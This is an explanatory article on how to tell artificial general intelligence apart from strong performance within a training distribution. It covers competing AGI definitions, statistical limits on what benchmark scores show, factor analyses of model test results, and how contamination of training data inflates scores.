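# Telling artificial general intelligence from superhuman performance within a training distribution

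## What "general", "narrow" and "training distribution" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's. Researchers contrast it with a narrow system, which can do only one task or family of tasks, however well. The narrow chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every human player but can do nothing else. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify. They can write code, translate, prove theorems and explain tax rules, but they learned from an enormous share of what people have written, so nearly every task a user brings may resemble something in their training. A system could in principle have thousands of separate narrow skills and succeed at the same list of tasks as a general one.

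In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that researchers took up the term "artificial general intelligence" around 2000 because they thought projects like Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, had drawn their colleagues away from broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as a pejorative, and points out that the supposedly limited work on games later advanced the whole field. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to an earlier paper, published by Mark Gubrud in 1997. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book's definition already required a system to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built.

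### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of words. At each position, a training program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The model learns whatever regularities improve its predictions, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry, without anyone programming them in.

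Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, writing out its reasoning each time, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the kind of reasoning that ended in a right answer more likely. Fields where a program can check answers exactly, such as formal proof and much of programming, are called verifiable domains.

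In both phases the developers decide what the examples are and how often each kind occurs. The training distribution of a system is exactly that: the kinds of examples in its training, with the frequency of each. The frequencies matter because of what pretraining minimizes. Write *p(x)* for the share of example *x* in the training data, and *ℓ(θ, x)* for the size of the error that a model with parameters *θ* makes on it. Training then amounts to a search for the *θ* that makes the average error small:

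*L(θ) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(θ, x)*

An example with *p(x)* near zero adds almost nothing to the sum, so training puts little direct pressure on the model to get it right. If the model handles such cases anyway, something it learned from the common cases has carried over. This is called generalization, which means good performance on cases that were not among the training examples.

### Why an unseen question can still be familiar

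Suppose someone trains a model on a million different multiplications of two four-digit numbers. There are 81 million such pairs, so a pair drawn at random will be new to the model about 99 times in 100. But it will have the same length, digits and pattern of carrying as many pairs in the training data. The question is unseen but in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training examples. The product of two nine-digit numbers, or of two numbers in base seven, is out-of-distribution because it differs from the training examples in a way that matters to the task. The distinction is a matter of degree. Five-digit numbers are closer to the training data than nine-digit numbers, and only a test would show whether writing "times" instead of the multiplication sign matters.

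Coverage is how densely the training examples sample the range of tasks on which a system is later tested or used. When coverage is dense, the system can do well by making small adjustments to cases in its training data, and a test with new questions won't reveal how small those adjustments were. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) makes this criticism of the foundation's own earlier ARC tests, abstract puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for AI systems for years. The foundation kept the scoring puzzles private, but they were of the same kind as the public ones, so a model trained on enough similar puzzles has little left to work out.

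The same is true in chess. Most serious games soon reach a position that no one has played before, and Stockfish plays such positions superbly. So success on a new case is, by itself, very weak evidence of generality, and it helps to distinguish degrees of novelty.

### Chollet's ladder of generalization

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the first ARC puzzles, proposed such a scale in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The scale ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle.

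Systems at the lowest level do not generalize at all. A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right reply to every possible position is an example, because its author has already covered every case. Local generalization is the ability to handle new instances of a known task. An image classifier trained on thousands of labelled photographs can tell cats from dogs in new photographs, and its developers knew beforehand roughly how the photographs would vary. Stockfish also belongs at this level, despite its strength at chess.

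Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations nobody listed in advance. Chollet's example is a household robot that could pass the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by going into a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee. Kitchens vary too much for anyone to list all the differences. Extreme generalization extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, across an open-ended range of fields. Humans are the example. Children now learn to program computers, which nobody could do a few hundred years ago, as the psychologist Gary Lupyan remarks in Scientific American. Neither evolution nor the experience of earlier generations had prepared them for it.

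Chollet also separated what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. If engineers expect flooded roads and write a rule for them, the car can handle the first flood it meets, but only because the engineers anticipated it. Developer-aware generalization is the stricter standard: the system must handle a situation that neither it nor its developers had encountered. Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives a related example from earlier language models. Staff patched failed prompts one at a time, and more than 25,000 people worked full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers. According to the book, small changes to a patched prompt could make it fail again. A user who tried only the patched wording would have mistaken the reviewers' work for the model's own ability.

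A task can also be new to the developers but not to the model. A company that trains a model on most of the public web does not know everything in the data. Its engineers may never have thought about Icelandic knitting patterns, even though the model has trained on hundreds of them. Succeeding at a task the developers did not expect is therefore no proof of generalization either. An outsider who knows neither the training data nor the developers' plans is unsure whether the task was new to the model and whether it was new to the developers.

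This is why Chollet's followers put so little weight on skill, meaning how well a system does a given task, regardless of how much training that took. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, developers can reach any level of skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system generalizes by itself. Chollet's followers propose to measure skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which is how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at a new task.

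### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its ability, and unpaid tasks don't count. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, like the definition because it focuses on what a system can do and offers a measure. They object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and that a capable system might earn nothing for legal or social reasons.

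AI still fell short of this standard in mid-2026. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis (Clark, *Import AI 464*, 2026). In July the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, completed 15.8% of them, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Clark gives 16.1%). The best score when the index launched in October 2025 was 2.5%, and the July figures predate the much stronger models of the autumn. OpenAI itself now talks about AGI less, and its new principles focus more on the present than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

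Morris and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, count two things separately. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Together these give a grid, with the examples that the group chose in 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
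|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | calculator software | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
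| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may perform far above that level on some. The tasks must include learning new skills, which the group considers essential because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. The group thinks "Competent AGI" best fits most older ideas of AGI, and that OpenAI's definition fits a higher level, "Virtuoso".

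The grid defines depth much more exactly than breadth. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up generality and what share of them a system must master. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the two columns with graded levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they did so because Morris and colleagues had made breadth a yes-or-no property. That seems a fair criticism, since a system that handles forty professions is much more general than one that handles two. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a team that overlaps with Morris's, have since begun to fill in the missing list of tasks by naming ten mental faculties to test. They also changed the comparison group. The 2023 levels rank a system against adults who have the skill in question, whereas the 2026 proposal uses a representative sample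 of adults who finished secondary school, a much easier group to beat at a specialized skill.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, give each a tenth of the total score, and set AGI at 100%. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. They state explicitly that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Their test doesn't cover the know-how of a doctor or an engineer, and it doesn't forecast automation.

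*ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition treats learning as the main requirement, while Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues include it as one of several, and OpenAI's definition does not mention it. The foundation regards OpenAI's definition as a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence.

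### How one system can pass and fail

A company could gather training data for one occupation after another until its system outperformed people in most of them. That system would be AGI by OpenAI's definition. But if it needed a hundred thousand worked examples to learn a new occupation that an apprentice learns in three months, it would not be AGI by ARC Prize's definition, however many skills it had. A newly switched-on machine that learns exactly as fast as a person would satisfy ARC Prize's definition. It would fail the other three until it had been taught, because it would know no history and could hold no job.

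The definitions also give different results for actual systems. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that models of GPT-4's generation were already AGI because they had the key property, generality. Morris and colleagues put the same generation at the lowest level of AGI because its answers were too often wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applied the DeepMind, Hendrycks and OpenAI definitions to the models that came shortly before GPT-6 and concluded that none of them was yet AGI, though they were superhuman at some tasks. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, although the model had just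 used fewer actions than the typical human on ARC Prize's newest test.

Part of this disagreement is about a word, and speakers can settle that part by saying which definition they are using. A practical problem remains under any of the definitions, because "most economically valuable work", "most cognitive tasks" and "any skill a human can acquire" all cover far more than anyone can test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that even tests built from realistic paid work consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do. On their account, testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding ordinary human tasks it cannot do. A few failures might not matter, because Morris and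 colleagues expect the threshold to be very high but probably below 100%. Testers have to rely on a sample of tasks to show that a system has reached the level, and the score will be too high if training covered those tasks more densely than the rest.

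## What a test score says about tasks that were not tested

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a score on it describes how well a system answered them. People who conclude from the score that the system "can reason", or that it will be good at a job, are inferring how it would do on tasks it wasn't given. Statisticians worked out long ago the conditions under which a sample supports such an inference, and most claims about AI systems fall far short of them.

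### What a sample of questions guarantees

Let *P* be a distribution of tasks, meaning a range of possible questions with a probability for each. A system's expected error under *P* is the chance that it answers wrongly when someone draws a question at random from *P*:

*ε(P) = Σ P(x) · e(x)*

Here *e(x)* is 1 if the system gets question *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Nobody can compute this sum for every possible algebra question, so a tester draws *n* questions and uses the share of wrong answers, *ê*, as an estimate. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

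*Pr( |ê − ε(P)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)*

With 1,000 questions, the right-hand side falls to 5% when *t* is √(ln 40 / 2000), or about 0.043. So if a system answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that its accuracy over the whole of *P* is between 85.7% and 94.3%. This holds regardless of how many questions *P* contains or how the system works internally.

The guarantee holds only if the tester draws the questions independently from *P* and the developers have not trained the system on them (a problem called contamination). Even then, it covers only *P*. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of AP questions should score about 95% on another random sample of AP questions. Adding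 questions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't extend it to other tasks. With a million questions, the margin would shrink to 0.14 points, but the tester would still have no figure for how well the model tutors a student who is stuck.

The *P* behind a real benchmark is often peculiar. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and its makers threw out every question that a leading model of the time could answer. Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that 41% of the questions are mathematics, and that the exam is almost useless for finding out which model is best at customer service. The best score was 38.3% when they wrote in January 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. That is a very large improvement on hard academic questions with short, checkable answers. The exam's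 makers had said that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

### When the tasks change

Suppose the system now has to do tasks from a second distribution, *Q*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then gives to a new user. For systems that give yes-or-no answers, they proved a limit on the new error, which in simplified form is:

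*ε(Q) ≤ ε(P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ*

They meant *P* to be the distribution of the training examples. But the bound applies to every predictor that the training method could have produced, so *P* can also be the distribution of a test, and *ε(P)* is then the error that the test estimates.

The term *d(P, Q)* is a divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. Any two predictors that the training method could have produced disagree with each other at some rate on *P* and at some rate on *Q*. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Disagreement matters because a test on *P* can't distinguish two predictors that agree on everything in *P*. For example, one spam filter might rely on the sender and another on the wording. If the two agree on all the office mail in the test, the company can't tell from a good score which one it has, and they may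 disagree on the new user's personal mail.

A tester can estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers. Roughly, the tester collects examples from both distributions and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does hardly better than chance, the distributions are close for this kind of predictor.

The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of the error on *P* and the error on *Q* that any single predictor can achieve. It is large when the same question has different right answers in the two settings. For example, the answer to "Can a 19-year-old buy beer?" is yes in Britain and no in the United States. If the users in *P* are British, the users in *Q* are American, and neither group mentions its country, no single predictor can answer correctly for both.

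The proof takes three steps. A system's error on *Q* is at most the best joint predictor's error on *Q* plus the rate at which the system and that predictor disagree on *Q*. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on *P* plus half the divergence. They can disagree on *P* only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors on *P*. Combining these steps gives the bound, where *λ* is the sum of the best joint predictor's errors on *P* and *Q*.

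If a system has an error of 5% on *P*, *λ* is 2%, and half the divergence is 0.10, its error on *Q* is at most 17%. When half the divergence is 0.60, the limit rises to 67%, and when half the divergence is 1, the limit exceeds 100% and the bound is useless. The last case is the realistic one for a large language model on tasks far from its test, because its parameters can take so many values that some pairs of possible models would agree on nearly everything in *P* and disagree on nearly everything in *Q*. The actual model may still succeed on *Q*, since the bound is only an upper limit, but anyone who expects it to succeed needs a reason besides the score on *P*, such as knowledge of how the model solves the problems.

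Engineers have tried to shrink the divergence by training a model to represent examples from *P* and *Q* in the same way internally. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example of a model that has matching representations and a small error on *P* but still fails on *Q*. For instance, a model might represent daytime and night-time photographs alike, but match daytime cats with night-time dogs and daytime dogs with night-time cats. It would then label every daytime photograph correctly and every night-time photograph wrongly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied what a learner must assume about the relation between the two distributions when it has labelled examples from only one of them. Success depends on similarities between the two. The "no-free-lunch"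 theorems of learning theory are a related result about all possible tasks taken together.

### Two systems with the same score

The effect on an average can be worked out with invented but plausible numbers. Say a system gets 95% of tasks right when its training covered them densely and 30% right when it didn't, and that a fifth of the work its owner gives it is of the uncovered kind. Its accuracy at work is then

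*0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%*

On a benchmark of covered tasks, the system would still score 95%. A second system that gets 90% of the uncovered tasks right would have the same benchmark score but get 94% right at work. The owner could discover the difference by sampling questions from the work itself, but even the 82% figure would average over very different cases. An employee whose tasks all fall in the uncovered fifth would get wrong answers 70% of the time.

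Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Benchmark scores also fit competing descriptions, and these are much less contrived. A high score on legal questions fits "good at legal reasoning", but also "good at legal questions that come with all the relevant texts" and "good at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". More questions written under the same rules won't show which description is right, because all three predict the same answers.

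Bayes' rule shows how much a given result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester starts with even odds between two hypotheses: the system is general, or training merely covered the tasks it does well. The rule is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio between the chances that each hypothesis gives to the result. These numbers, too, are only illustrative. On familiar material a general system passes with probability 0.95 and a merely covered one with probability 0.90. After a pass, the tester's belief that the system is general should be

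*0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%*

On unfamiliar material the general system passes with probability 0.8 and the covered one with probability 0.1. A pass then moves the belief to

*0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%*

The general system is less likely to pass the unfamiliar test than the familiar one, but a pass on the unfamiliar test is better evidence of generality because a system that is strong only within its training distribution would probably fail it. A failure would lower the probability that the system is general to 18%. Matching one pass on unfamiliar material would take 39 passes on familiar material, and only if those 39 results were independent. They rarely are, because the same training run may have covered all the tests.

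The calculation also depends on whether the test material was in fact unfamiliar. If the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that training covered it, a pass should raise the belief only to 64%. Outsiders can seldom rule out that it did, so a hard new test can lose most of its value as evidence.

### Why exams work for people

People routinely use test scores to judge how others will do on tasks that were not tested, and they are usually right. Someone who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, although the exam doesn't test how they handle nervous clients. Riemer and Peter use this example to argue that the link exists only for humans. They argue that when a language model passes, it shows only that it can produce answers to legal questions that look right.

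Mancoridis and colleagues explain more exactly why exams work. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways, though endless ways are possible in theory. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get nearly every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the error. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a smallest set of questions on which every misunderstanding that people really have leads to at least one wrong answer. Good exams consist of keystones, and they work for a language model if its possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no human does, it may answer the whole keystone correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

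Memory is probably also a large part of why a test score says less about untested tasks for a model than for a person. A law student has a few months to prepare and forgets most of what she reads, so the practical way to pass is to learn principles that apply to many cases. A model can train on every published practice question. It often learns the principles too, but its score is weaker evidence of this than the student's is.

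Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, a model failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example of a concept it had defined correctly, it was wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

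These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates may be far lower now. The theory also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which makes the comparison with people seem more clear-cut than it is. That assumption is plausible for a haiku but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which plenty of psychology students can define and still overlook in a story about a friend's bad relationship. The experiment does show that the assumption behind exams can fail for a system that talks like a competent student, so testers have to check it for each kind of system.

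Psychologists write a personality or intelligence test for a particular population and adjust it until the answers fit a statistical model of the trait. In that model, each answer depends on the person's level of the trait, how strongly the question reflects the trait, and some noise. Psychologists can then check whether the test works the same way in different groups. It has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nobody should interpret an AI model's score on a human test as a human trait until researchers have shown such invariance between humans and AI models. They compare doing so without this evidence to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean the robot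 was dead.

Personality tests show how easily a model's score can look human. Respondents rate statements from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses some of them, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against extraversion. If half the statements are reversed and a model answers 4 to all of them, its average is exactly 3. In one large human sample, the averages for the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look like a fairly typical person.

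A language model's scores on several tests may correlate as people's do without predicting how it behaves on other tasks. Reynolds describes a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated much as theory predicts for people (0.47 between sexism and racism, for example), but they did not predict how the models behaved in matching practical tasks. In the terms of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the questionnaires had some convergent validity (they agreed with tests of similar things) but lacked ecological validity (relevance to real settings). A more basic problem, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), is that researchers lack the theory that would connect a score with an ability, because they don't yet know how a language model's processing works or whether they can meaningfully compare it with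 human thought.

According to Reynolds, companies advertised AI legal research tools as "hallucination-free" because the tools looked up their sources in authoritative databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, each gave false or unsupported answers to more than 17% of queries. Over 60% of the Thomson Reuters tool's answers were incomplete. The vendors had inferred from the quality of the databases that the finished answers would be free of hallucinations, but had no observations to support that inference.

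Reynolds shows that adding more tests doesn't automatically close such a gap. Suppose a model gets 90% of legal questions right when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a decisive case, because neither test measured omissions. A law firm can remedy this simply by sampling its own requests and checking the finished memos. In Reynolds's constructed example, finding one defective memo in 200 gives 95% confidence that the true defect rate is below 2.35%. The firm can then use the product for that kind of request without any opinion about whether the model can "reason legally". This works because the firm knows its *Q*, whereas someone who claims that a system is generally intelligent has no such list of requests to sample from.

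### Whether breadth repairs the inference

A person's results on a varied set of tests are good evidence about how they will do on other tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single factor, *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers measure *g* by giving many people a set of tests and finding the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this one number typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ. Versions of *g* from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts performance at work and in education. Psychologists still dispute whether *g* is a real mental capacity or a by-product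 of many overlapping processes, but the test results are good evidence in either case.

Researchers have repeated the analysis with language models and found an even stronger common factor than in people. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and the end of 2025. Of these, 19 had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variance among those 19. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found 65.6%.

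This is weaker evidence of generality than it looks, because the models in these samples differ from a sample of people in ways that would produce a common factor anyway. If a company doubled its training data for mathematics, law and programming with every new model, its models' scores in all three would rise together, and the analysis would find a powerful general factor even if the three skills had nothing in common. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by measuring how much better or worse each model did than its release date would predict. The common factor's share of the variance then fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high. But correcting for dates can't remove everything, because models of the same age also train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a richer laboratory can buy more data and computing power for every subject at once. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac,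 who studied 591 models, compared their general factor to "crystallized" intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. They found little sign of "fluid" intelligence, the ability to work out something new.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline from 92% among the models of March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among those of the next six months. Krakauer attributes it to specialization, as laboratories' methods diverged. The idea is interesting, but the evidence is thin because each group contained only seven models with complete scores. Benchmarks on which every model scores above 90% would also weaken the correlations, because the models' scores would differ so little. For the reasoning models that came after September 2024, Krakauer found signs of a second factor, separating depth of search from breadth of recall. That comparison used four models and four benchmarks,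 too few for any test of significance.

A strong common factor could also mean that the benchmarks are redundant. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own 75% figure as evidence that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and proposes adding tests of more basic mental tasks for variety. Both explanations may be partly right. In either case, the factor summarizes benchmarks of academic knowledge, mathematics and code, the areas in which developers have trained their models most intensively, so it does not support conclusions about dissimilar tasks.

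Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI uses ten broad abilities, chose their tests for variety from the start. They took the ten from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of factor analyses of human test scores. These are the scores behind GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57%, out of ten for each ability:

| Ability | What the tests involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
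|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | finding new rules, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
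| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling fluently and without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A broad test clearly helps here, because someone who tested GPT-5 only on reading and mathematics would have given it full marks and missed its complete failure to store new memories. The figures are old, though. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two scores on their official page, although several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5.

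The total is less informative than the separate scores. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would total 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it could not remember a colleague's name from one week to the next. Any weighting of the parts raises a similar problem. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average counts law nearly six times as heavily for no stated reason. Hendrycks and colleagues at least chose equal weights deliberately, to favour breadth.

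Their list also relies on findings about people. Decades of data show that a few planning tests reflect how well a person plans in general. No comparable data exist for models, and a developer could train a model on exactly the kind of puzzles the planning tests use. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new questions or switch to better tests. But the new questions would still cover the same ten abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe publicly in some detail.

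Testers might therefore look for breadth among out-of-distribution tests in particular, since a model that copes with one departure from its training may cope with others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examined this idea. The researchers further trained two families of openly available language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used at most 128 training examples, all from one dataset. During this training, they repeatedly measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others, which contained the same sort of question with different material.

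A model that improves on familiar examples usually improves somewhat on unfamiliar ones too, which would make its raw scores on different unfamiliar datasets rise together. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each out-of-distribution score from the familiar score at the same moment and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They found no consistent relationship between doing better than expected on one unfamiliar dataset and doing so on another. For some pairs of datasets the differences rose together, and for others one rose as the other fell. The same pair could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

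This result is compatible with the strong common factor in Krakauer's data. Krakauer compared different models and counted their shared improvement as part of the factor, whereas Boglioni and colleagues followed one training run at a time and subtracted the improvement on familiar material. Their question is closer to the one that matters for generality, which is whether, when two systems have the same familiar score, success on one unfamiliar test predicts which system will succeed on the next. In this experiment it did not. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, the experiment covered a single language task, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the test data had been in the original training. Frontier models may be more consistent, but a developer who claims so would have to show it on several tests that differ from the training in different ways.

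## How training comes to cover the test

A developer who collects most of the public web also collects any tests people have posted there, along with discussions, translations and imitations of them. Developers can also generate imitations on purpose. Outsiders can detect copied questions fairly easily, but they can find almost no sign of reasoning habits that a model learned from imitations of a test.

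### Copies of the questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found copies of test problems without access to any training data. They gave a model only the first part of each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and counted how often it supplied the rest word for word. One problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly (it asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power) and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a different question about divisors.

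Given the first 60% of each problem, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing them in full. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen models, so skill at guessing how mathematics problems end does not fully explain its earlier results. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same pattern in Qwen models, which could reconstruct about 58–60% of MATH-500 but at most 3% of the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition.

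Copies of test problems in the training data can also mislead researchers about training methods. Several groups had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had only made Qwen better at retrieving memorized answers. Long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways, but the explanation fits the completion results well.

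Developers try to remove copies of benchmark questions from their data before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a common method. A program searches each training document for any run of eight words that also occurs in a benchmark question, and the developers delete the documents that match. In the most affected part of the K2-Horizon data, 0.026% of documents matched.

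Exact copies of test questions still get into training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in the data used for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. The problem seems to be getting worse. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), models that have only been pretrained can now reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

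### Reworded and translated copies

A filter that looks for shared runs of words will miss a test question that has been reworded or translated into Korean. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for "semantic duplicates", training examples so close in substance to a test question that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained such a function with different variable names and a different method.

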